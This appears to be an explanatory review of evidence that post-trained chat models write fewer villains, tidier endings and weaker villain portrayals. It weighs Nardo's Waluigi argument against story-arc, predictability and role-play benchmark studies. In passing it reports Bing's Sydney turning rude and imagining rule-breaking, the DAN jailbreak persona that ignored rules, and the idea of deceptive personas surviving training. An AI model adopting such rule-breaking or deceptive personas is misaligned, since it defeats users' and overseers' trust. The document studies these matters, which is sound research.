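# Evidence that post-trained language models under-produce villains and dark plot turns

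## How a chat model learns to tell stories, and why its villains matter

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn such programs into chat models, the assistants that answer questions, write code and, on request, write fiction. Researchers report that chat models left to choose a plot write stories with tidy endings and little tension, and that chat models asked to play a character portray villains less faithfully than heroes. These findings bear on an AI safety argument that Cleo Nardo made in 2023, that training a language model to behave well makes it easier to elicit a badly behaved opposite. This is called the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's spiteful rival in Nintendo's games. If Nardo is right, a well-trained model should produce villains easily, and a shortage of them needs explaining.

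### What a base model learns from stories

Every chat model starts as a base model, which its developers train only to predict text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage:

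P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The same arithmetic applies to plots. If a story opens with a stranger asking for shelter on a winter night, the model gives a probability to each possible continuation. The probability that the stranger robs the household is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations in which that happens. Nobody can compute this sum directly, so researchers estimate it by generating many continuations and counting how many include the robbery. A base model's narrative prior is the set of probabilities it gives to characters and events in this way.

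Nardo described the same idea using characters. A text might come from an honest expert, a liar, or a novelist writing a liar. Let P(X) be the model's starting weight on source X, and X(text) the probability that X would have produced the text so far. After reading the text, the model's weight on X is roughly proportional to P(X) × X(text), and its next word comes from the weighted mix of all the sources. Marks, Lindsey and Olah apply a similar idea to current assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In their account, the first phase of training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The character a model speaks as is called its persona. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter text on the same work, leaves open how complete this account is and whether it will still hold as later training grows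 longer and more intensive.

The narrative prior depends on the training text, which the developers of the Olmo models, unusually, publish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 5.9 trillion tokens, roughly three-quarters from web pages, 14 percent from academic PDFs and 7 percent from computer code. The list has no separate collection of novels, so most of the fiction presumably comes from what people have posted online. The developers also removed adult sites, raised the share of science and software pages well above their share of the web, and ranked pages with a quality filter whose examples of good text included chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. They tuned the mixture for benchmark scores in areas such as maths, code and question answering. Any of these choices could reduce the amount of dark fiction in the training text before assistant training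 begins.

Current base models have already had some assistant training. After its main training run, the Olmo 3 base model trains on another 100 billion tokens, of which about 6 percent are instructions paired with answers and another 8 percent are worked reasoning. Comparing this base model with its chat version may therefore understate the effect of assistant-style text on a model's stories.

### The three stages of post-training

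Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. *Tülu 3* (2024) described an open three-stage recipe, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adopted and Olmo 3 developed further.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now from requests paired with example answers, so it learns to respond as an assistant where a base model might have continued the request. Olmo 3's instruction-following version uses about 2.15 million prompts. About 60 percent of them cover maths, coding, logic and tool use, about 5 percent come from safety datasets, and 302,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from older models with answers from GPT-4.1, so when a WildChat user had asked for a story, the new model probably learned from one written by another chat model. Small regularities in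 such data can carry over to the new model. The developers of OLMo 2 found that instructions mentioning a cut-off date tended to be paired with answers that began by identifying the speaker as an AI language model, and filtered those instructions out.

Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model from the previous stage. Olmo 3 uses about 260,000 prompts here, and roughly a tenth come from safety datasets, twice their earlier share. In many of the pairs, a large model wrote the chosen answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer, and no reader compared the two. In others, GPT-4.1 did the judging. If stories grow milder at this stage, the cause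 may therefore be how the larger model writes or which answers GPT-4.1 favours, rather than anyone's decision to mark down villains.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from example answers. A scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version Nardo had in mind, people rate answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. *Tülu 3* introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a sum is right. Olmo 3 mixes maths and code with general chat, where another language model judges the answers. No program can check in the same way whether an antagonist is frightening, so any direct effect on fiction has to come from the chat portion. Training on the rest could still change a model's style as a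 side effect.

### The parts of the Waluigi argument

Nardo wrote the essay in early 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, had turned rude and rebellious in a series of published conversations. Its running example is Bob, a character who speaks against croissants in a dialogue. Someone who met Bob on the first page of a novel might suspect that he secretly loves croissants and lives under a regime that bans them. Nardo held that a language model's continuation reflects the same possibility, mixing a sincere Bob (the "luigi") with a Bob who is pretending (the "waluigi"). The essay supports this with several claims that it doesn't separate, and they lead to different expectations about fiction.

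One claim is that a language model learns from its training text to expect a stated rule to be broken, because people write rules down where others break them. A forum that forbids discussion of pink elephants, for example, has probably had trouble with people discussing them. In fiction, this would favour stories in which a character defies a prohibition, especially when the main character resembles a chatbot with a list of instructions. The wiki entry *waluigi effect* gives an example from February 2023. In screenshots that purport to show the exchange, a user asked Sydney for a story about itself, and Sydney wrote about a version of itself that wanted to be free and broke its rules.

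A further claim is about information. Describing a character takes many details, such as what it knows, how it talks and what politeness or deceit amounts to. Turning that character into its opposite takes only a change of sign on some of the traits. Nardo wrote this as

K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. The left side is the length needed once the luigi is already available. Nardo thought a measure based on the model's own probabilities, −log₂ P(X), came closer to what happens inside a model. By that measure a character with a prior probability of 1 in 1,024 costs ten bits to specify. If post-training pays the cost of specifying a good character in detail, a short instruction should be enough to produce an equally detailed bad one. Chat models should then play villains about as well as they play heroes,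 at least when the villain mirrors the hero.

How much this saves depends on how hard the villain was to find before. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply to Nardo, argues that training toward a good trait will not make its opposite easier to elicit when the trait is simple and already common in the training text, and the opposite is there too, because there are few bits left to save. One reader of the essay noted that a fictional rival usually resembles the original in everything except one key difference. "DAN", a persona that users summoned from ChatGPT with a long prompt, ignored the rules but stayed friendly and informative. Reversing one trait of an assistant produces a rebel of that kind. It may not make it much easier to produce a patient, scheming murderer, who differs from an assistant in far more than his attitude to rules.

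Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They treat a model as a blend of components, each of them a probability distribution Pᵢ over outputs, with weights βᵢ that add up to one:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Z rescales the probabilities so that they also add up to one. Suppose training raises Luigi's weight by δ but keeps the model as a whole within ε of its original behaviour. For small changes, the shift in the model's log-probabilities is approximately the sum of Δβᵢ × vᵢ, where vᵢ is component i's log-probability profile, centred on its average. The increase in Luigi's weight alone contributes a shift of size δ‖v_Luigi‖. If ε is smaller than that, other weights must change to cancel part of the shift, so either components that resemble Luigi lose weight or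 components that oppose Luigi gain it.

This result is narrower than it may sound. The weights must still add up to one, so when there is only one opposing component, it can grow only if the friendly components lose more than Luigi gains. The sharpest version of the theorem assumes that no friendly component loses any weight. A lone Waluigi would then have to shrink, so the conditions that would force it to grow cannot all hold at once. The compensation also disappears if training lets behaviour move freely. Lee and colleagues offer the analysis as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have located such components in any particular model.

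Nardo's third argument is based on the structure of plots. Stories pair heroes with antagonists, and authors often make the antagonist the hero's opposite. In *101 Dalmatians*, a kind couple who love dogs meet Cruella de Vil, who is cruel and wants the dogs for their fur. A reader who has met the couple can partly predict her character. A model that has learned this pattern should add antagonists to its stories without being asked and make them contrast with its heroes. But Cruella is a separate person, and her arrival does not make the couple less kind. A model could likewise write good villains without any change to its assistant persona. One of Nardo's readers went further and suggested that a chatbot that opposes a villain in a story becomes less likely to turn into one.

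The last claim is that the flip tends to be permanent. A waluigi can stay polite indefinitely because it is pretending, but a sincere luigi would have little reason to be openly hostile, so one hostile line all but rules it out. Nardo conjectured that a conversation would therefore drift toward the waluigi and stay there. If this is right, the model's fiction should contain heroes who turn out to have been evil all along and villains who do not reform. Its story arcs, the rise and fall of the protagonist's fortune, should often end low.

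Readers soon found a gap in the reasoning. Suppose Luigi always answers A, Waluigi answers A or B with equal chance, and the model starts with equal weight on each. Every A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi. After ten of them the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the chance that a B will ever appear is one half, however long the conversation runs. Defenders replied that a model reads only a limited stretch of text at a time. If it sees just the last ten answers, Waluigi's weight never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B must come eventually, and if Waluigi answers only B from then on, the model never switches back. This argument works for short windows, but a window of a hundred answers lowers the minimum weight to about 1 in 10³⁰, and Olmo 3 can read about 65,000 tokens. Real models may, however, add up many small hints less reliably than they pick up a single obvious one. Nardo accepted that the flip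 was not inevitable. Human fiction also has many characters who turn from bad to good, such as Scrooge.

Nardo also argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback would fail to remove deceptive waluigis and might make chatbots worse. Another reader predicted the opposite: as training text included more conversations in which an assistant stays helpful throughout, models would learn that such conversations do not follow the rules of fiction. Anyone with access to both a base model and the chat model made from it can compare them for waluigi-like behaviour. Whether the inverted-persona claim survives such tests depends on the evidence on personas. Stories are a useful place to start because the patterns Nardo relied on came from them.

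### What "under-produce" can mean

The claim that chat models under-produce villains can mean three different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Villains may appear less often. A researcher can test this by giving many models, or many human writers, the same open prompt and counting the stories that contain a character who means harm. This count is most relevant to Nardo's point that stories with heroes also have antagonists.

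Post-trained models may write dark plot turns less often. A dark plot turn is an event in which a character does deliberate harm, or in which the protagonist's fortune falls and does not recover. A story can have one without a villain, as when a fishing boat sinks in a storm and everyone aboard dies, or have a villain but little darkness, as when he makes threats and soon apologises.

A model may write villains badly even when a user requests them. The relevant measure in this case is character fidelity, or how closely the portrayal matches the traits in the description. A model might almost never introduce a poisoner unprompted and still write an excellent one on request, which would suggest a change in its defaults more than a gap in its abilities. A poorly written poisoner is harder to interpret, because the model may have the ability without using it, or may never have learned how such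 a person thinks.

There are two competing explanations for the shortfall. According to the suppression account, a base model readily writes villains and dark turns because it learned them from human fiction, and post-training makes the model less likely to write them without removing the ability. If so, a suitable prompt or a little further training should bring them back.

On the weak-prior account, the model was unlikely to produce villains and dark turns even before post-training, and it modelled them poorly. Removing the restraint that post-training added would therefore recover little, because the model never learned to write convincing villains.

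Each account could explain a different kind of shortfall. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that an OLMo base model wrote more conflict into its continuations of *New Yorker* stories than the human authors had, and that the fully post-trained version wrote less. This favours suppression as the explanation for the shortfall in conflict. But writing plenty of conflict doesn't require writing a villain with coherent motives, and a base model could still be bad at that.

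## What plots chat models write when left to choose

Stories by people and chat models may end differently simply because they start from different premises. To avoid this problem, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, had GPT-4 write plots from the premises of existing films. They collected 819 plot synopses of recent English-language films from Wikipedia, leaving out famous films that GPT-4 might have memorised. For each film, they reworded the title and opening situation, changed the names, and gave the result to GPT-4 along with the genre. GPT-4 then wrote its own synopsis of about the same length as the original.

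### How GPT-4's film plots differed from human ones

Sixteen readers, who had studied English or had experience in analysing stories, annotated 440 of the synopses, with three readers for each. The synopses averaged about 700 words. The readers assigned each one to one of seven story arcs, in a scheme that extends one by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. Four of the arcs end high:

- Rags to Riches, a steady rise
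- Man in a Hole, a fall and a recovery
- Double Man in a Hole, two falls and two recoveries
- Cinderella, a rise and a fall followed by a large final rise

The other three end low:

- Riches to Rags, a steady fall
- Icarus, a rise and then a sharp fall
- Oedipus, a fall and a recovery followed by a final fall

Two unhappy arcs, Riches to Rags and Oedipus, made up almost a quarter of the human synopses and 3 percent of GPT-4's. Riches to Rags accounted for 14.6 percent of the human synopses and 1.3 percent of GPT-4's, and Oedipus for 9.3 percent and 1.7 percent. Rags to Riches was more common in GPT-4's synopses, at 13.0 percent compared with 4.4 percent of the human ones. More than half of GPT-4's synopses were Man in a Hole, which was also the most common arc among the films. GPT-4 therefore wrote crises but usually restored the protagonist's fortune afterwards. This leaves fewer unhappy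 endings than Nardo's argument would suggest, although an arc describes only what happens to the protagonist, not whether any character is wicked.

GPT-4 might simply overproduce whatever is common. Training can sharpen a model's output, which means that likely outputs become more likely and unlikely ones rarer, whatever their content. If p is an arc's original share, a simple form of sharpening replaces it with

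p^α / (sum of p^α over all seven arcs), with α greater than 1

Sharpening widens the gaps between arcs but cannot change their order. Among the films, Riches to Rags was 3.3 times as common as Rags to Riches, so sharpening should have widened its lead. In GPT-4's synopses, it was instead a tenth as common as Rags to Riches. Sharpening could explain the growth of Man in a Hole, but it could explain this reversal only if GPT-4's base model already produced the happier arc, Rags to Riches, more often. Tian and colleagues did not test a base model, so their data can't rule this out.

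Sharpening probably plays some part in the plots chat models write. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas for others to write up. The models' stories were more alike than the human ones, and the most advanced models in particular converged on a generic average plot. But an average of human plots would still include a fair number of unhappy endings, and GPT-4's synopses had very few.

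GPT-4's synopses also reached the major setback and the climax earlier than human synopses did. The readers marked the sentence at which each of five turning points occurred: the opportunity that sets the story going, the change of plans that fixes the main goal, the point of no return, the major setback and the climax. The first three fell in about the same places in both sets of synopses. Tian and colleagues also noticed, but did not measure, that plots felt flatter when they introduced the setback and climax briefly and resolved them quickly.

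To trace the emotions in each plot, the researchers had GPT-4 identify the main character and give three adjectives for that character's feelings in each sentence, such as "anxious" or "relaxed". A published word list scores each adjective from 0 to 1 for valence (how positive the emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). On average, characters in the human synopses had lower valence and higher arousal than those in the model-written ones. Both gaps widened from the midpoint to the end, where GPT-4's setbacks and climaxes also came too early.

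Tian and colleagues treat arousal as a sign of suspense, but it measures the character's agitation, which may differ from the reader's. A character can sleep soundly while the reader knows there is a murderer downstairs. GPT-4 chose the adjectives for both its own synopses and the human ones, so a habit of describing its own characters cheerfully would exaggerate the gap in valence. The arcs, which people classified, are more reliable evidence and also show GPT-4 favouring happier plots.

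All the GPT-4 synopses came from one version of the model, released in 2023. A synopsis also leaves out most of what makes a scene tense, so the comparison cannot show how GPT-4 would have written these plots in full. Tian and colleagues suggest, as "one possible explanation", that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have pushed GPT-4 towards a positive, helpful manner.

Another possible explanation is that models plot badly because they understand plots badly. In a test of this, GPT-4 correctly located the turning points in a synopsis 25 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro and 47 percent for human readers. A poor grasp of plot could well explain a climax in the wrong place, but it less easily explains why the mistakes lean so heavily towards happy endings.

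In interviews after a follow-up experiment on prompting, one reader complained that characters in GPT-4's stories make a plan and everything goes according to it. Conflicts often ended with people "talking it out" or with some "community effort". Another reader could not choose between two sets of stories because both had very positive endings, which the reader found "annoying".

### Full-length stories by 2026 models

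Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *StoryScope*, with newer models and much longer texts. They took 10,272 short stories by human authors from Books3, a large collection of digitised books, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a writing prompt of at most 120 words from each. Five models then wrote a story for every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the human originals, there were 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words. The models refused only 24 of more than 51,000 requests, so refusals cannot explain any difference in the plots.

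Russell and colleagues had GPT-5.1 turn 600 of the stories into structured outlines, compare outlines that came from the same prompt, and propose questions on which the writers differed. Merging duplicates left 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story because there were too many to annotate by hand. Two people checked 240 of the answers, and Gemini agreed with them slightly more often than they agreed with each other. A classifier trained only on the answers to questions that weren't about style could still separate human from machine stories, with a score of 93 out of 100.

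Thirty features separated human stories from those of all five models especially reliably. These are the ones that bear most on plot:

| Feature | Human stories | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist's choices are morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Resolution comes through understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Protagonist's own choices drive the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
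| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |

The models resolved stories through acceptance far more often than the human authors did, which matches what readers of GPT-4's stories complained about. In a story about two sisters fighting over their father's farm, a resolution through acceptance might have one of them realise that she never wanted the land. If outside events resolved the story instead, she might lose the case and have to leave. Both can be good endings, but only the second requires something bad to happen.

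Part of the difference in subplots may come from length. The prompts asked for about 6,200 words on average, but Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi wrote about 3,000, which left less room for a second plot. Length cannot be the whole reason, though, because Claude and GPT-5.4 wrote slightly more than the human authors, and a feature made the list only if it distinguished all five models from the human authors.

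The figure for moral ambivalence describes only protagonists, and a protagonist who is not ambivalent could be clearly good or clearly bad. None of the thirty features concerns an antagonist. The result is consistent with chat models avoiding morally compromised characters, but it does not show how often they write villains.

*StoryScope* also covers only part of what "left to choose" might mean, because the premises came from human authors and the models chose only how to develop them. One prompt asked for a story about a bioarchaeologist who examines badly burned human remains for the police in Charlotte, North Carolina, so a model could not pick a gentler subject. A model with a free choice of subject might write even milder stories.

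*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared human short stories with stories by eight models from four families and found similar tidiness in the models' characters. The models' characters were more often stereotypes and more often changed during the story, for example from sad to joyful. The average machine-written character was also "closed", meaning that the reader has nothing left to wonder about by the end. The paper connects these habits with a tendency to write stories that teach a lesson, which is consistent with *StoryScope*'s finding that machine narrators comment on their themes.

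The five models in *StoryScope* plotted their stories differently, so general claims about "AI fiction" fit some models better than others. Events escalated least in Claude's stories, which tended to have epilogues and quiet endings. GPT-5.4's stories subverted the reader's expectations 41 percent of the time, against 27 to 36 percent for the other models, and tended to leave reconciliations partial or ambiguous.

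### How early a story gives away its ending

A list of features describes a finished story. Tension depends on what a reader expects while still in the middle of it. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, devised a way to measure this called 100-Endings, which has four steps:

1. A program divides the story into sentences and selects stopping points between 10 and 99 percent of the way through, skipping those that follow a very short sentence.
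2. At each stopping point, the language model Qwen3-32B reads the story so far and describes how it will end. It does this 100 times independently, with the randomness turned up so that the predictions vary.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each prediction with the actual remainder of the story and answers yes if they match and no if they don't.
4. The proportion of "no" answers is the no-rate at that point.

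A no-rate of 0.85 means that 85 of the 100 predictions were wrong. A story's mean no-rate is the average over all the stopping points, and its late no-rate is the average over the last fifth of the story. A third score, retention, measures how much of each peak's height in the curve is left at the lowest of the next ten points. Low retention means that questions in the story are answered almost as soon as they come up.

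Sui and colleagues applied the measure to *New Yorker* stories from 1945 to 2019, two collections of amateur fiction, and stories by ten chat models. The models were the leaders on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test scored by another language model. Each had written one story for each of 32 prompts.

| Stories | Number | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 261 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% |
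| Tell Me a Story (selected amateurs) | 100 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% |
| StoryStar (unselected amateurs) | 100 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% |
| Ten chat models | 320 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% |

The chat models' stories were the easiest to predict, but they scored higher on EQ-Bench than the *New Yorker*'s, 82 to 79 out of 100. None of the benchmark's 22 criteria directly measures tension.

The *New Yorker* is a demanding standard, since its authors revise for months and its editors reject most submissions. StoryStar's amateurs are a fairer comparison, and the models do better against them than the table suggests. Longer stories tend to score slightly higher, and the models' stories were about half as long as StoryStar's. When Sui and colleagues adjusted the mean no-rate for word count, the models were 0.101 below the *New Yorker* and StoryStar was 0.096 below it, a nearly identical gap. The models and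 amateurs differ in the last part of the story, where the models scored lowest in every band of story length, however Sui and colleagues measured length. GPT-4's synopses also departed furthest from the films in that part.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a late no-rate of 0.137, meaning that about 86 of every 100 predictions in the last fifth of its stories were right. The same model produced the flat escalation in *StoryScope*, so two quite different methods gave consistent results for it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.329, between the two groups of amateurs. A writing procedure that Sui and colleagues designed raised the late no-rates of all three models tested, but none reached the *New Yorker*'s level.

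The reliability of these scores depends on the two Qwen models. Five humanities scholars rated the tension of six stories, and their average ratings put 11 of the 15 pairs in the same order as the no-rate. This is encouraging, but six stories are too few to establish a correlation. Three of the scholars also judged 600 of the predicted endings. Where two of them agreed, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer 68 percent of the time, close to the scholars' 71 percent agreement with each other. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which let Qwen accept a prediction that got the broad direction right but required the scholars to check that a specific event occurred.

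Qwen3-8B, the judge, was least accurate in the last third of the story. It agreed with the scholars less there than elsewhere, even though the scholars agreed with each other more. The late no-rate, which shows the largest difference between human and machine writers (0.607 against 0.215), depends on these judgments. Random errors would not produce a difference that large, but errors that favoured one kind of writer could. The check could not have detected such errors because all six of its stories were machine-written.

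The predictor, Qwen3-32B, could introduce bias because it is itself a chat model. If chat models converge on similar plots, it may guess another model's ending more easily than a human reader would. If it also tends to predict happy endings, an unhappy ending will count as unpredictable simply because it is unhappy. It did predict a dark turn in at least one case. Three-quarters of the way through a machine-written story about a lighthouse keeper, some of its predictions had a character called Callum find the old man Fergusson dead. In the actual story, Callum decides to come home in the spring, the two spend a quiet Christmas together, and nobody dies. The no-rate at that point was 0.92.

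A more recent test suggests that models still fall short on surprise. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (November 2026) compared texts of about 250 words by GPT-5.5 and by human writers. GPT-5.5 scored clearly higher on coherence and at least as high on empathy, engagement and complexity. It scored lower on surprise, with an interval of 2.34 to 2.48 against 2.60 to 2.82 for the human texts. The difference is modest, and 250 words is too short to show whether a writer can keep an ending in doubt. When human readers rated eight openings of suspense stories for surprise, an unmodified model scored 3.38 and the human writers 3.52, but eight stories are too few to establish a difference that small.

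### Whether "positive" is the right word

*StoryScope* makes it hard to apply Tian and colleagues' description of machine stories as "homogeneously positive" to newer models. Of the five models it tested, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the tidiest endings, with long passages of winding down after the climax, but also the bleakest settings, with 88 percent of its stories tagged as bleak and oppressive. The prompts can't be the only reason, because all the writers worked from the same ones. The same Gemini model did the tagging, so the exact figure warrants some caution.

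"Positive" covers three properties that often, but not always, occur together. A story has happy content if good things happen to its characters or they feel good. It has a tidy ending if the ending settles the questions the story raised. It has low tension if the reader is seldom in doubt about what will happen. A story in which a woman dies after making peace with everyone she has wronged has unhappy content and a tidy ending. A story about a rescue from a flooded mine can be tense until the last page and still end happily.

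Darkness and unpredictability don't always go together in the 100-Endings scores either. Joy Williams's *New Yorker* story "The Fellow", in which a guest at a writers' residency vanishes in a flood, has a mean no-rate of only 0.403, far below the average for chat models. The gentle lighthouse story scored high at the point where Qwen predicted a death. A story with a low no-rate may therefore still contain harm, and a prompt that makes a model less predictable may not make its stories darker.

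The best evidence here on how happy the plots are is still the set of arcs that readers assigned to synopses by GPT-4, a 2023 model. The evidence on 2026 models is mostly about tidiness and tension. It shows that they resolve conflicts neatly, often through a change of heart, and make their endings easy to see coming, but not how often their protagonists end badly. A human reader could find that out by assigning Vonnegut's arcs to *StoryScope*'s stories.

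The mix of grim settings and neat plots may partly reflect what models focus on when they plan a story. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave six models a list of 200 story requirements, divided equally between style, events, characters and setting, and had them choose 20. Compared with requirements about events, the models chose those about style 1.78 times as often and those about setting 1.28 times as often. When the instructions stressed creativity, they chose events 19 percent less often than under basic instructions and settings 36 percent more often. Choosing from a list is not the same as writing, but a model can make a setting bleak through description alone, while a dark plot turn needs an event, and events were among the categories these models chose least.

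Chat models can also write grim passages when a human partner has taken the story in that direction. In *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (2026), people and models took turns writing the same story. The models closely followed their partners' changes of tone, both into and out of negative emotion. In one story, a model built on a threat already in the plot by describing dangers lurking in the shadows and severe punishment for anyone caught sneaking out of the village. Humans introduced most of the lasting changes of direction.

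## How well chat models play villains on request

When a user asks for a villain, a weak portrayal must come from something other than a tendency toward gentle plots. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well chat models play such characters with a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. They found that the models play characters less faithfully as the characters get worse, and they blame safety training, the part of post-training meant to keep models from causing harm. The decline looks real, but several of their own figures fit that explanation badly.

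### How Moral RolePlay scores a performance

The characters come from CoSER, an existing collection of scenes from books. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also one of the models tested, placed each character on one of four moral levels and gave it traits from a list of 77, such as "Loyal" and "Deceitful". Villains are scarce in the collection, so Yi and colleagues picked 200 characters from each level, which gave them 800 characters in 325 scenes. Jean Valjean, from *Les Misérables*, is a paragon, and in his scene he must decide whether to let a court convict an innocent man of Valjean's crimes. Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king of *Game of Thrones*, is a villain who faces a starving, hostile crowd.

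In the prompt, Yi and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert actor, name the character, and require it to write only in that character's persona and tone. They then provide a profile and a scene description, but no example performances. They chose the actor framing to separate poor acting from refusal to engage with an unpleasant subject. The separation is incomplete because a model may accept the part and still hold back while playing it.

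Another language model then judges character fidelity. It lists every point at which the character's words, actions or thoughts don't fit the profile, and rates each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of all the severity ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates longer performances, which have more room for mistakes. Suppose a model plays a poisoner who speaks four times. The judge gives a 3 because she confesses to her victim's sister for no reason, and a 2 because she panics when the profile calls her calm. Then D is 5, Dₘ is 3 and T is 4, so S = 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

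Yi and colleagues ran 18 entries, counting some models twice because they can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. These are the average scores, with the number of negative traits that Gemini gave to the 200 characters at each level:

| Moral level | Mean score | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | 3.21 | 2 |
| 2. Flawed but good | 3.14 | 89 |
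| 3. Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 | 514 |
| 4. Villains, who set out to harm others | 2.62 | 934 |

The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59. Under the formula, this is slightly more than the penalty for one extra slip of the mildest kind per character. A character would also lose about this much by speaking four fewer times, even without extra mistakes, so the comparison works only if villains speak about as often as paragons.

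Two checks suggest that the decline doesn't depend on the details of the prompt. When Yi and colleagues told models "You are the character of" instead of "You are playing the role of", the villain average moved from 2.60 to 2.61 and the paragon average from 3.19 to 3.13. They also compared seven models' answers with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the paragon average stayed at 3.23 and the villain average fell from 2.59 to 2.57. A change of 0.02 is too small to support their suggestion that reasoning may make models overcautious about bad characters, and individual models moved in both directions. DeepSeek-V3.1 played villains better with reasoning (2.82 against 2.71) and GLM-4.5 played them worse (2.55 against 2.69).

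### Scheming that turns into shouting

An average score can't show what goes wrong in a portrayal, but Yi and colleagues describe one scene in detail. Maeve, an ancient queen and master of manipulation, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid and calculating king. In the original novel, she tries to seduce him by taking the shapes of other women, and he turns her away because she is his brother's wife.

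Claude Opus 4.1, using reasoning, turned this into a shouting match. Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he threatens to send her back "in pieces". The judge deducted 16 points across the two characters. Seven were for rage and physical aggression from characters whose profiles describe self-control. The other nine were for giving away secrets: Maeve reveals where a key is, and Erawan talks about his brother.

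The preprint of the same title by Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also includes a version of the scene by GLM-4.6, the Chinese model that scored highest on villains. In it, Maeve smiles, hints at a "memory of home" and probes for weakness, while Erawan stays amused and reveals little. The judge deducted eight points, partly because Erawan admits to being bored. If Maeve spoke five times in each version, her score under the formula would be 1.25 in Claude's scene and 3.35 in GLM-4.6's.

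Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression, so a model asked to write a nasty character falls back on aggression. But skilled deceit is also harder to write. To lie well in dialogue, Maeve needs a false story that fits what Erawan already knows, and the reader has to notice the lie although she never admits to it. A threat needs neither, so it might be easier to write even for a model with no safety training. The scene also involves a seduction, which a model that avoids sexual material would have had to replace with something else.

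The preprint's figures for single traits partly support the contrast between deceit and aggression. A trait's penalty is the average deduction for characters who have it. Among villains, the penalty was 3.55 for "Hypocritical", 3.54 for "Deceitful" and 3.33 for "Cruel". Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully in *Trainspotting*, was one of the easiest villains to play, with a penalty of 1.29. Kate, who manipulates nearly everyone around her in *East of Eden*, was one of the hardest, with a penalty of 3.70.

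The pattern has exceptions. The hardest villain to play, at 3.88, was John Beecham from *The Alienist*. His listed traits are violent, paranoid, withdrawn, cruel and melancholy, and none of them involves deceit. Three of the five easiest villains, including Begbie, are labelled "Manipulative". Among villains, the penalty for that label was 3.39, only slightly above the penalty for cruelty. The clearest example of aggression replacing scheming is still a single scene, the one with Maeve.

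### Whether safety training explains the gap

Scores fall at every step from better to worse characters, but by far the largest drop, 0.43, comes between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. The drop from egoists to villains is only 0.09, although the worst characters should be affected most if safety training holds villains back. The number of negative traits rises by about the same amount at both steps (425, then 420), so the drop in score is not proportional to the increase in negative traits the model has to portray.

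Yi and colleagues could answer that an assistant's training opposes selfishness as well as cruelty. Developers train chat models to serve the user, and an egoist serves himself. Once a character's whole outlook conflicts with the assistant's, making him more villainous may not make him much harder to play. This is plausible, but it changes the explanation. A model would struggle to play a vain uncle who wants the larger share of an inheritance because all of its post-training, of which safety data is only a small part, taught it to be helpful and agreeable.

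The trait penalties are also mixed evidence for the safety explanation. As it would predict, negative traits have the highest average penalty, at 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. But the preprint also breaks down the ten most common traits by moral level, and "Loyal" has the highest penalty at all four levels. The penalty was 3.74 for loyal villains and 3.43 for loyal paragons, both higher than the 3.33 for cruel villains. No safety policy discourages loyalty. A likelier reason is that loyalty depends on a character's history with other people, and a short profile and a single scene may not give the model enough of that history.

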